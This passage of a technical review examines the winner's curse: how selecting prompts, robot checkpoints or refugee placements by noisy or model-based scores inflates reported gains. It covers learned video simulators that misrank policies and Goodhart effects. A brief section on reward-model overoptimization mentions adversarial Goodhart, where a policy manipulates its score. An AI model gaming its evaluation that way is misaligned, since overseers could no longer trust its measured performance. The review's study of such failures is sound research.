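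Hu and Tang also tested shrinkage, which moves each score towards the group average in proportion to how much of the spread in scores is error. They estimated the error from the items on which two rewrites gave different results, and counted the remaining spread as real. When they picked winners on 16 items, the winners' average lead over their generation differed from the held-out figure by 5.0 points before shrinkage and 0.6 points after. However, the rewrites came from runs that had selected on 256 items, so this test does not fully cover repeated selection on the same 16.

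In complete runs that selected on 16 items, shrinkage cut the average bias in the reported gain from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the typical error of a single run (the root mean square) only fell from 15.5 points to 10.7. Shrinkage compares the rewrites within a generation, so it cannot detect luck that they all share, including the luck that the current instruction has built up on the selection set. A small audit, which scored the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 unused items, removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. It needed a tenth as many evaluations as the run itself.

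Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not lead to better instructions. With 16 items, Hu and Tang compared three such rules with simply keeping the best rewrite whenever it scored higher:

- A significance test accepted almost nothing. On TREC with the smaller model, it let through two changes in eight runs, against 22 for simple acceptance, and the real gain was 7.4 points lower.
- Choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below simple acceptance on average.
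- A rule that used a pilot run to estimate how good rewrites usually are ended 2.1 points below.

The last two differences could be due to chance. A developer can therefore correct the reported score without getting better at choosing, just as overstatement can change while selection regret stays the same.

The same inflation appeared in GEPA, a published tool that optimises instructions. With 16 validation items, the measured gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. On TREC, the measured gain was 38.8 points and the real gain 19.2. With 256 items, measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points, but the real gains were no larger than with 16. The smaller set allowed about ten times as much search for the same number of evaluations.

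### Common and private luck in a set of starting scenes

In robotics, the counterpart of a selection item is a starting scene. In the WorldGym run described earlier, every policy started from the same 170 frames. Luck in the choice of frames cancels in the ranking only if it helps every policy equally. One checkpoint may do better than another when a drawer is seen from the left, and a set with many such views favours that checkpoint. More rollouts from the same scenes will not remove this advantage, so it acts like policy-specific error as long as the scenes stay fixed. The rest of the rollout noise is chance within a scene, because a policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

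Suppose that in the invented sweep of fifty checkpoints, the 100 rollouts per checkpoint start from 100 fixed scenes, and that common luck, private luck and chance within a scene each account for a third of the variance in rollout noise. The averages would then be as follows (own arithmetic).

| Measurement of the winner | Average result |
|---|---|
| Score that won the sweep | 79.7% |
| Score when rerun from the same 100 scenes | 77.7% |
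| Score when run from 100 fresh scenes | 75.6% |
| True success rate | 66.4% |

The winning score is one point lower than in the earlier version of the sweep, where common luck did not cancel. Rerunning the winner from the same scenes removes only half of the overstatement due to luck, because the winner's private luck with those scenes remains. Running it from fresh scenes removes the other half. The remaining 9.2 points of overstatement come from policy-specific error, which fresh scenes in the same simulator cannot reveal.

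A developer without spare scenes can adapt nested cross-validation to the existing rollouts, without retraining the checkpoints. The developer picks the best checkpoint on 80 of the 100 scenes, records its score on the other 20, and repeats this until every scene has been used once for scoring. In this example, the result would average 75.2%, slightly below the fresh-scene figure because a checkpoint chosen on 80 scenes is, on average, slightly worse than one chosen on 100 (own arithmetic). This only works if the scenes have not already guided earlier development.

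Private luck accumulates when a team repeatedly develops its policy on the same scenes. Suppose the team trains ten variants, keeps the one that scores best, and trains the next ten from it. If the new variants inherit the winner's private luck and each adds some of its own, the score rises further every round. With equally good variants whose added luck has a standard deviation of 2 points, five rounds of ten would raise the score by 15.4 points without any real improvement, while comparing fifty variants in one round would raise it by only 4.5 (own arithmetic). The growth must eventually slow, since there is a limit to how well a policy can suit a fixed set of scenes. The inflation in Hu and Tang's runs also grew more slowly in later generations.

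Drawing new scenes for each round keeps a policy that won by luck from benefiting from the same luck in the next comparison. This doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. When Hu and Tang tried the equivalent in one setting, with three runs, the final gain did not increase. Keeping some scenes out of development altogether at least gives the team a score free of this luck. These precautions may matter more for rollouts than for written tasks, because rollouts of the same policy in the same scene can vary by chance. Hu and Tang expect a larger winner's curse where this noise differs between candidates.

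### WireCraft's best observed checkpoints

Robotics developers sometimes use the same rollouts to choose a policy and to report its score. *WireCraft* (Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which robots in a conventional physics simulator plug in connectors, route wires through clips and lay them in channels. The benchmark scores measure performance in this simulator, so they contain no policy-specific error, and only rollout noise can inflate the winner's score.

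For the connector task, Zhu and colleagues trained four policies that work from camera images and saved between 5 and 23 checkpoints of each. They kept the three checkpoints per policy that most often brought the connector within 2 cm of the socket, ran each of these 64 times, and reported the best. They state that they selected checkpoints using the evaluation rollouts and call the resulting figures "an optimistic, best-observed estimate".

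The size of the bias is hard to determine. The best policy, ACT, reached the socket in 60.9% of its rollouts, and a success rate near that level, measured over 64 rollouts, has a standard deviation of 6.1 points. If all 20 of its checkpoints had been equally good and had each received 64 rollouts, the best score would be 11.4 points too high on average (own arithmetic). The real bias is probably smaller, because the checkpoints seem to differ in quality. Insertion success rose from 3% at 25,000 training steps to 30% at 100,000. The winner was also the final checkpoint, which the developers could have chosen in advance without any bias.

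The best score reported for π0.5, the weakest policy, is 6.2%, which is only four successes in 64 rollouts. Its three retained checkpoints together had five successes in 192 rollouts, or 2.6% (own arithmetic). π0.5 also had only five checkpoints to choose from, while ACT had 20, so selection had fewer chances to inflate its score. The gap between the two policies is far too wide for this difference in checkpoint numbers to change their order, but it could change the order of policies with closer scores.

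Insertion success comes from the same rollouts and checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues note that they did not optimise it separately, but some of the luck probably carries over because a connector has to reach the socket before it can go in.

Elsewhere in the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues did not use the rollouts that produced the scores to choose checkpoints. For clips and channels, they evaluated each policy's final checkpoint. For tests on a real robot arm, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest prediction error on five held-out demonstrations. This keeps checkpoint selection from inflating the success rates on the real arm, although prediction error can be a poor guide to which checkpoint will work best.

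But the real-robot tests involve another selection. Zhu and colleagues added simulated training data to real demonstrations in three different mixtures and ran 20 trials per mixture and task. Their headline improvement of 15 to 65 points over real demonstrations alone uses the best mixture for each task. If three mixtures all had a true success rate of 65%, the best result would be 9 points too high on average (own arithmetic). Luck of that size cannot explain the 65-point gain on connectors, but it could explain much of the 15-point gain on channels, which is three extra successes in 20 trials.

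## Refugee matching: a learned model that predicts gains where none exist

Fresh scenes and held-out items remove luck from a winner's score, but they cannot correct an evaluator that makes the same mistake about the same candidate every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines such an evaluator in refugee placement. A resettlement agency assigns each arriving family to a city and wants as many people as possible to have work after 90 days. In 2018, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed training a model on past arrivals to predict each person's chance of employment in every city. An optimiser then chooses the placements with the highest predicted employment, subject to each city's capacity.

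To measure the benefit, the agency would need to know how people would have fared in cities they never went to. The 2018 study predicted these outcomes with the same model that had guided the placements, an approach Bastani and colleagues call model-based evaluation. That study and a similar one by Ahani and colleagues from 2021 reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. A learned simulator plays a similar role for a robot policy, predicting the outcomes of actions that no robot has carried out.

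### A placement problem that no policy can win

Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American data in the 2018 study. They drew each refugee's age, education, country of origin and other traits from the published frequencies, and assigned past arrivals at random to 43 cities in their real proportions. The chance that a person with traits x finds work in city c is

f(x, c) = ½ f_X(x) + ½ f_L(c),

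where f_X depends only on the person and f_L only on the city. Some people find work more easily than others, and some cities have more work, but no one benefits more than anyone else from a particular city. The arrivals fill every place. If city c has n_c places, total expected employment is therefore ½ Σ f_X + ½ Σ n_c f_L(c), and swapping two people changes neither sum. Every placement has the same expected employment as a random one, so the true gain is always zero.

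They trained a prediction model on 33,000 of these refugees, optimised the placement of 1,000 new ones, and recorded the gain the model predicted. They repeated the optimisation for 250 sets of new arrivals. The predicted gain was around 60% with gradient-boosted trees, the method used in the 2018 study. If 34% of refugees find work without the optimiser, as in the real data, a 60% gain is about 20 percentage points (own arithmetic).

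Two other kinds of model, LASSO and honest random forests, predicted smaller gains that were also illusory. LASSO is a regression that sets weak effects to zero, and honest random forests use separate data to build decision trees and to estimate outcomes from them. All three models were well calibrated and fairly accurate on new refugees, so the usual checks would not have revealed the problem.

Bastani and colleagues then rescored the placements with 250 models of the same kind, each trained on a bootstrap sample, a random redraw of the original training data. The false gain did not shrink with LASSO, shrank but stayed large with boosted trees, and mostly disappeared with honest forests. Honest forests are still not a safe choice, because they produced sizable errors in both directions in other versions of the simulation. The ranking of the three methods also changed between versions. The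 60% figure therefore applies only to one method in one simulated setting. It shows that this kind of evaluation can produce a large estimated gain where none exists, but Bastani and colleagues state that it does not prove the real placements ineffective.

The researchers searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* to find out how common the practice is. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to narrow 875 papers to 111 based on their titles and abstracts, then read those in full. Fifty-five papers estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of the 53 evaluated the decision with the same model that had produced it. The most common defence was the model's accuracy, in 25 papers, followed by the stability of its results, in 19. Nine papers gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted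 for the optimisation. The survey covers only one journal and only papers whose abstracts claim an improvement, so model-based evaluation may be more or less common elsewhere.

### A nearly perfect line and its worst point

A one-dimensional example in the paper shows how an accurate model can recommend a terrible choice. The decision is a single setting t between 0 and 1, such as a robot's gripping force. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak of y_max at t₀, then falls in a straight line to zero at t = 1:

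f(t) = y_max · t/t₀ for t ≤ t₀

f(t) = y_max · (1 − t)/(1 − t₀) for t > t₀.

The data cover all settings evenly, contain no noise and are unlimited. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, βt, by least squares. The best slope is the average of t·f(t) divided by the average of t². The first average is (1 + t₀)y_max/6 and the second is 1/3, so

β = (1 + t₀)y_max/2.

The line rises over the whole range, so the optimiser chooses t = 1. The predicted outcome there is (1 + t₀)y_max/2, but the true outcome is zero.

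The line's average squared error is ε(4 − ε)y_max²/12, where ε = 1 − t₀, and it approaches zero as the peak moves towards 1. If the outcome is a success rate that peaks at 100% when t = 0.99, the root-mean-square error is 5.8 points and the correlation between predicted and true rates is 0.98. Up to the peak, the line is never wrong by more than 1.5 points, but at t = 1 it predicts 99.5% when the robot never succeeds (own arithmetic). The average error is small because large errors occur only in the last 1% of settings, but the optimiser picks its setting from that 1%.

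The example depends on a sudden collapse in performance, which may be rare when there is only one setting. Bastani and colleagues argue that such errors can occur in more places when a problem has many inputs, and that the drop at each need not be as steep.

### Why a second model repeats the mistake

In the line example, using separate data for choosing and evaluation, as Varma and Simon did, does not change the prediction. With unlimited data, both halves give the same line, so the line fitted to the evaluation half also predicts 99.5% at t = 1.

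More generally, let R be the evaluation model's prediction minus the truth for a given person and choice. On average, the model's estimate of a policy's value equals the true value plus the average of R over the policy's choices. If R is only noise from a limited sample, an evaluation model trained on a separate sample has new noise unrelated to those choices, so R averages zero over them. If R comes from the form of the model, it is much the same in the model used to optimise the policy and the model used to evaluate it. The optimiser has selected choices that the first model overestimates, so the evaluation model overestimates them too.

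A more flexible model can fit a peak as well as a line, but it needs regularisation, a penalty or restriction that keeps it from fitting noise, and this creates systematic errors of its own. A second example in the paper has two cities, A and B, and one trait x that averages zero. The true outcome is bx in both cities, with b positive, so placement makes no difference. Nearly all past arrivals went to B, so it is hard to tell from the data whether x matters in both cities or only in B.

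Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which is smallest when the effect is split equally, so it assigns b/2 to x in general and another b/2 to x in B. The resulting predictions are right for B, at bx, but wrong for A, at bx/2. Anyone with a negative x appears better off in A, so the optimiser assigns them there. The predicted gain averages b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero. A ridge regression on new data splits the effect in the same way and so confirms the false gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that if arrivals in A become rarer as the data grow, the average prediction error can go to zero while the false gain remains.

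Learned simulators have similar gaps. If the recordings contain few failed grasps, the simulator has little data on what happens after one, and two simulators trained on the same recordings will probably make similar predictions about it.

In the invented sweep of fifty checkpoints, policy-specific error contributes 8.8 points to the winner's overstatement. Suppose the developer trains a second simulator whose policy-specific errors are as large as the first one's and correlate with them at 0.8. On fresh rollouts in the second simulator, the winner's score would still be 7.0 points too high on average. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 4.4 points too high (own arithmetic). Close agreement between two simulators of the same kind is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

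### The reply with model-free estimates

Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both refugee-study teams. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by re-estimating the gains on real American data without relying solely on the model's predictions.

The simplest method is inverse probability weighting (IPW), which uses only people the agency happened to send to the city the algorithm would have chosen. It weights each person by the inverse of the probability of that placement, so people in rarely used cities stand in for the many others the algorithm would send there. The estimate uses only real outcomes, but it is imprecise because, with dozens of cities, few people's actual placements match the algorithm's choices.

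Augmented IPW (AIPW) starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the real outcomes of the matching people:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ [μᵢ(gᵢ) + 1(Aᵢ = gᵢ) · (Yᵢ − μᵢ(Aᵢ))/πᵢ].

Here gᵢ is the city the algorithm assigns to person i, Aᵢ the actual city, μᵢ the predicted chance of employment, Yᵢ the actual outcome (1 for employed, 0 otherwise) and πᵢ the probability of the actual placement. 1(Aᵢ = gᵢ) equals 1 if the two cities match and 0 otherwise. If the placement probabilities are correct and the algorithm did not learn from the evaluation data, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A local variant replaces πᵢ with the share of people assigned to a city by the algorithm who actually went there.

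The table gives the results of the basic versions in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The observed employment rate was about 34% in both data sets.

| Method | Gain with the 2018 study's data and model | Gain with all 2016 arrivals and a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| AIPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
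| AIPW, local variant | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

Bansak and colleagues also varied how they estimated the probabilities, whether they pooled small cities, and whether the algorithm placed people all at once or as they arrived. All 30 resulting IPW and AIPW estimates are positive, from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six of the intervals include zero. The researchers conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original gains.

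The estimates make a real gain likely but leave its size uncertain. The thirty positive results all come from two overlapping sets of people, so they are far from thirty independent confirmations. The IPW interval for the original data is also compatible with a true gain of half the model-based figure. An average gain can also hide losses for some people. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that algorithmic matching would have led to lower employment for some groups of arrivals than the agency's earlier policy did.

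Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have avoided the bias because regularisation pulled the predictions towards the average. If the models understated real differences in how well people and cities match, the true gain could exceed the predicted one. This would also help to reconcile the two papers, because the simulation by Bastani and colleagues has no such differences to understate, and every difference the optimiser uses is an error. That simulation resembles Smith and Winkler's case of equally good options, in which disappointment is greatest.

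### How far the analogy with robots holds

The refugee optimiser chooses a city for each of 1,000 people and can select a favourable error each time. A developer with fifty checkpoints has much less freedom, because they must choose one whole policy, with both its favourable and unfavourable errors. Suppose fifty policies are equally good, there are 100 scenes and unlimited rollouts, and the simulator's errors on each combination of policy and scene are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Picking the best-scoring policy separately for each scene would inflate the average score by 22.5 points, while picking one policy for all scenes would inflate it by only 2.2, because each policy's errors mostly cancel when averaged across scenes (own arithmetic).

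But the errors cancel only if they are independent. A simulator that overrates a certain way of grasping will, in nearly every scene, overrate a policy that grasps that way. The invented sweep, with its policy-specific error of 6 points, assumes some consistency of this kind. The false gain of 60% is therefore a poor guide to what a finite list of checkpoints will produce, but fresh data fail to expose the error for the same reason. Running the winner again in the same simulator repeats the simulator's error, just as reading the fitted line at t = 1 a second time repeats the Refugee model's error.

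Robot developers have a clear advantage over resettlement agencies because they can run the winning policy on a real robot, whereas an agency cannot send the same person to two cities. Developers have to rely on real trials because IPW would rarely work for robots. An episode consists of many successive actions, and the probability that a recorded episode matches a new policy's choices falls with each one.

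Bastani and colleagues think the winner's curse is worst with a medium amount of data, which is enough to train a model that passes the usual checks but not enough to test its recommendations precisely. A robotics team with thousands of recorded episodes and time for a few dozen real trials per policy is in much the same position.

### When a simulator reverses the order of two policies

A biased simulator can also rank two policies in the wrong order, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes this notion of exploitability exact. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π in reality, with later rewards counting for less, and J′(π) the same quantity in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

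J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

The main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, every imperfect simulator reverses the order of some pair of policies, unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or all of them are equally good in reality or in the simulator. The proof uses a small change that improves a policy in reality but makes it worse in the simulator. Applying that change and its opposite to the policy gives a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the paper shows that the two rankings must be identical. The result holds even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies. It assumes finite numbers of states and actions, which is an idealisation for a robot with cameras and continuous movements.

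Fifty checkpoints contain no open set, so the theorem does not apply to them. Skalse and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the reward function is imperfect instead of the simulator, and showed that most finite sets of policies have some informative imperfect reward without reversals. A counterexample with three policies rules out an equivalent guarantee for simulators. One policy earns the reward at every step, one never earns it, and one earns it some of the time. Every simulator ranks these three correctly, so no imperfect simulator gives a different but harmless ranking. The counterexample does not imply that a simulator must reverse some pair in a short list of policies.

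The paper also limits how large a reversal can be, and this limit covers finite sets as well. Suppose that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and that about h steps count. Let δ be the largest difference between the simulator and reality in the probability of any next event, over all states and actions. Then no two policies can be reversed by more than

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

in both reality and the simulator. With h = 40 and δ = 1%, the limit is 28% of the maximum total reward. It falls to 3.8% for δ = 0.1% and to 0.4% for δ = 0.01% (own arithmetic). A guarantee against all but tiny reversals therefore requires extremely accurate predictions. Actual reversals can be much smaller than the limit. In two examples in the paper with h = 10, the largest were 0.66 and 4.35, against limits of 8.79 and 8.52.

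### Goodhart effects and rare large errors

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, describes four mechanisms behind this, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Two of them apply directly to a finite list of policies.

Regressional Goodhart arises whenever a score is an imperfect measure of the goal. It occurred in the earlier sweep with normal errors, where the winner's true performance fell short of its score on average but still improved with more candidates.

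In extremal Goodhart, selection leads outside the range in which score and goal were related. The fitted line also illustrates this. Suppose a developer draws K settings at random and keeps the one with the highest prediction, which is always the one with the largest t. With the peak at 0.99, the winner's true success rate averages 87.5% at K = 14, the highest average for any K. It falls to 77.5% with 50 settings and 19.8% with 500, while the predicted rate climbs to 99.3% (own arithmetic). *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as selection becomes stronger.

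*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned scores for language models, explains the other two. Causal Goodhart occurs when the score rewards something that merely accompanies quality. For example, longer answers are usually more informative, but selecting for length can yield answers that are longer and no more informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that manipulates the score, which a checkpoint trained without the simulator has had no opportunity to learn.

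Adding candidates can also become useless, even if their range of behaviour stays the same, when the simulator occasionally makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, that is, if e^(cx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every c > 0. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very high total, most likely only one of them is extreme. If that one is the simulator's error, the winner may be no better than a policy picked at random.

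*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the score as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the relation between score and goal weakens only slowly as selection becomes stronger. If it follows a power law, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers can turn negative, and further selection then does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls these outcomes the weak regime, where selection becomes useless, and the strong regime, where it becomes harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the result also depends on how the errors are related to the goal, and gives an example in which large errors occur with low true quality.

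A simulator score cannot exceed 100%, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Rare errors still have a similar effect if they are large compared with the true differences between policies. Suppose one checkpoint in a hundred in the invented sweep behaves in a way that the simulator always turns into a success, so it scores 100% and wins. The table shows the winner's average true success rate (own arithmetic).

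| Candidates | No glitches | Glitches unrelated to quality | Glitches in checkpoints with a true rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.9% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| 50 | 66.1% | 63.7% | 59.7% |
| 500 | 68.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% |

The chance that the pool contains at least one such checkpoint is 8% with 8 candidates, 39% with 50 and 99% with 500. If the glitches are unrelated to quality, a search through 500 checkpoints does no better than a random pick, which averages 60%. If they affect weak checkpoints, the search does ten points worse than a random pick. In the second column, the winner does best, at 64%, with about twenty candidates.

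When a simulator has rare glitches, a higher score near the top no longer indicates a better policy on average, and a winner's large lead over the other policies is more likely to come from a simulator failure than from a breakthrough. Watching the winner's generated rollouts may expose a crude glitch, such as an object that jumps into the gripper. An error that looks physically plausible will show up only when the policy runs on the real robot.

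## WorldGym and later tests: which robot policies the simulators overrate

In the invented sweep, the simulator's policy-specific errors were random, unrelated to how good a checkpoint was or how it moved. Tests of actual learned simulators have found more systematic errors. Some kinds of policy score too high and others too low, so a developer who keeps the top scorer is more likely to pick one of the overrated kinds.

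### OpenVLA with and without noise

WorldGym's simulator is a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To simulate a policy over hundreds of actions, it generates frames in blocks, using the most recent frames and the next few actions to produce one frame per action. Quevedo and colleagues trained the first version on recordings from nine kinds of robot and on data from LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator of manipulation tasks. They also added rollouts of OpenVLA in LIBERO, so the training data included examples of how this policy moves.

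They then ran OpenVLA in both simulators, with 32 rollouts for each of LIBERO's four task groups. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that also reads images, judged the generated frames. Finally, they tested three versions of OpenVLA with increasing amounts of random noise added. The reference in the table is LIBERO, so no real robot was involved.

| Policy | Tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Score in the learned simulator | Difference |
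|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% | −22 points |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% | −16 points |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% | −28 points |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% | −31 points |
| Low noise | All | 9% | 50% | +41 points |
| Medium noise | All | 6% | 28% | +22 points |
| High noise | All | 0% | 12% | +12 points |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the simulator underestimates policies whose actions resemble its training data and overestimates unfamiliar ones, but preserves rankings. They checked how it ranked the four task groups for the original policy and how it ranked the three noisy versions. Neither check compares the original with a noisy version. Averaged over the four groups, the original succeeds 66.5% of the time and scores 42% in the simulator, while the low-noise version succeeds 9% of the time and scores 50%. A developer choosing among these four policies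 by score would pick one that fails about nine times in ten. The simulator would overstate its success rate by 41 points, and the selection regret would be 57.5 points (own arithmetic). The low-noise version's score has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but even equal scores would hide the 57.5-point difference in success rates.

The noisy versions are both unfamiliar and weak, so either property could explain why they score too high. The first four rows suggest that unfamiliarity is the cause, because low success alone did not lead to overrating there. The simulator underrated OpenVLA even on the tasks where it failed more than half the time. But the overrating shrank as more noise made the actions stranger. Perhaps a robot that moves almost at random rarely gets close enough to an object for the simulator to show a false success.

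Later versions do not settle the direction of the simulator's errors. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The abstract of a talk on *WorldGym* by Yang, one of the system's developers, describes tests that start from real robots' camera images and reports that simulated success rates correlate highly with real ones. Real trials are a better reference than LIBERO, but a high correlation requires only that simulated and real success rates, plotted against each other, lie near a rising line, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding.

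*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between success rates in its learned simulator and in LIBERO, a physics simulator. That rules out large irregular errors relative to LIBERO among the policies tested, but it doesn't show whether strong policies score too low. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* adds that such agreement depends on the policies tested. A simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new states.

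### Completed tasks after failed grasps

Most recordings of robots show successful demonstrations, so a simulator that learns from them may show an object rising even after the robot misses its grasp. *DreamTrue* measured how often this happens.

Four policies each attempted 60 cases in RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots. The cases covered three tasks (hammering a block, passing a block between hands, and placing a pair of shoes), each with ordinary and unfamiliar surface textures. The experimenters recorded all 240 action sequences and replayed them in two learned simulators, DreamTrue and the older Ctrl-World. People who did not know which simulator or policy they were watching judged the generated videos by majority vote.

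| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes, of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures, of 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Average score minus average true success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Average error per combination of policy, task and texture | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |

Ctrl-World turned 18% of failures into successes and 14% of successes into failures. Across the 24 combinations of policy, task and texture, it raised the count of successes by 22 in some and lowered it by 9 in others (own arithmetic). As with a lenient judge, the false successes help weak policies most.

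With ten cases per combination, this test is too small to measure each policy's error precisely. The tilt in the fitted line is also mild. If the invented sweep had the same slope, 0.919, and nothing else changed, the selection regret would rise only from 5.1 to 5.5 points (own arithmetic).

*DreamTrue* also tested unfamiliar movements by shifting the end point of the arm's movement in 160 recorded scenes. Three people then checked the simulated videos for implausible interactions, such as an object moving without contact. They found such defects in 54% of the videos from Genie Envisioner, 48% from EnerVerse-AC, 16% from DreamDojo and 7.5% from GE-Sim 2.0. Not every defect of this kind produces a false success.

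DreamTrue's own rate fell from 48% to 6% after extra training that needed no new robot data. In this training, a second model penalised visible defects in videos of altered movements. Others have instead collected more varied data. PlayWorld, as *DreamTrue* describes it, learns from robots that interact with objects autonomously, and FACT learns from failed attempts.

### Fewer sampling steps and a different winner

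A diffusion simulator runs faster if it removes noise in fewer steps, but image quality usually drops somewhat. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* shows that the number of steps can change which policy ranks first. The study ran three general-purpose policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, in five versions of a simulator, using ten steps and then two. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 510 rollouts per policy for each combination of version and step count. The study compared the results with real-robot success rates from the earlier OpenVLA evaluation.

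With ten steps, the correlation between simulated and real success rates across all combinations of policy and task was between 0.49 and 0.62. With two steps, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 in three of the five versions, which now ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. The other two versions, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.67, still ranked all three policies correctly. Their image encodings had also been trained on how one frame leads to the next, while those of the first three had been trained only to reproduce single frames.

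Correlations within each policy barely changed in the three versions that failed. The simulator's results still separated Octo's easy tasks from its hard ones, but they no longer placed Octo correctly relative to OpenVLA. This is a clear case of policy-specific error, because the policies and starting frames were the same in both settings.

Image quality was a poor guide to which versions would fail. One of the three versions had a decoder (the part that turns the encoding back into an image) that could also use an earlier frame. At two steps, this lowered its pixel error by 7% relative to the standard version, but its correlation with real success rates was also lower, at 0.15 instead of 0.21. Each version was trained only once, so retraining could change which versions fail.

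A developer under time pressure may well screen fifty checkpoints with the two-step setting and then test only the finalists with the ten-step setting. If the screening discards the best checkpoint, the developer won't test it at ten steps.

### Similar failure rates, different failures

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven learned simulators on a larger scale. The benchmark includes LIBERO and a real humanoid robot, but the results here come from 20 tasks in RoboTwin. Five policies attempted each task 50 times in RoboTwin and again in the learned simulators from matching starting conditions. Three of the five were versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data.

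For each task, Zhang and colleagues correlated the five policies' simulated success rates with those in RoboTwin, then averaged over tasks. The best simulator, DW05, reached 0.60 and the next best 0.26. Four others were between −0.08 and 0.17, and DreamDojo was at −0.31, so it tended to give worse policies higher success rates. When the policies were rerun in RoboTwin, the two sets of RoboTwin results correlated at 0.94, so rollout noise explains little of the simulators' disagreement with RoboTwin.

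Ctrl-World's correlation was only 0.17 here, against 0.86 in the *DreamTrue* test, although both tests used RoboTwin as the reference. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. *DreamTrue* pooled its three tasks, so part of its correlation could come from the simulator reproducing which tasks are harder. It also replayed recorded actions, while in *WorldFailBench* each policy reacted to the generated frames, so an early error could change later actions. The policies and tasks differed too. *WorldFailBench*, the stricter test, is closer to the real problem of choosing a checkpoint, because its candidates attempt the same tasks and respond to the generated frames.

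A simulator may reproduce a policy's success rate but not the way the policy fails. Two experts labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong, and a third settled their disagreements. When a policy called FastWAM tried to arrange blocks by size, 88% of its attempts failed at an identified stage in RoboTwin and 86% did in DW05 (own arithmetic). But 66% of attempts in RoboTwin failed at grasping the small block, compared with only 20% in DW05. The rest of DW05's failures were spread over reaching, placing and later grasps.

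A developer who relied on DW05 would underestimate the grasping problem. The overall failure rates also agree only because errors happened to offset each other for this policy, so another checkpoint that grasps better but is equally weak at placing could score much too low. Across all policies and tasks, correlations for individual failure stages averaged between −0.12 and 0.10 in the seven simulators, compared with 0.90 between two runs of RoboTwin.

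Zhang and colleagues also looked at small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which success in RoboTwin dropped by at least 30 points, then measured the drops again with new random seeds. In one case, a policy's success at adjusting a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. For this change, four simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

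The simulators understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. The way the pairs were selected somewhat exaggerates this result, because a drop from 100% to 0% can be understated but never overstated. The direction of the change is a fairer test. The best simulator got it right for 69% of changes in position, 59% in orientation and 76% in size, while a rerun of RoboTwin got at least 95% right in each group. A policy that works only in a narrow range of conditions may therefore look nearly as robust in the simulator as one that works everywhere.

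### Errors of the video model and errors of the judge

A policy's score can be wrong for three reasons. The video model may generate an outcome that would not have happened, the judge may score the video incorrectly, and the policy may behave differently because generated frames do not look like its camera images. Some studies can separate these causes better than others.

| Study | Policies | Judge of generated videos | Reference | Sources of error that remain mixed |
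|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | OpenVLA and three noisy versions | GPT-4o | LIBERO | All three |
| *DreamTrue* | Four | People | RoboTwin | Almost none: mainly the video model |
| *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* | Three | Claude Opus 5.5 | Real robot | All three |
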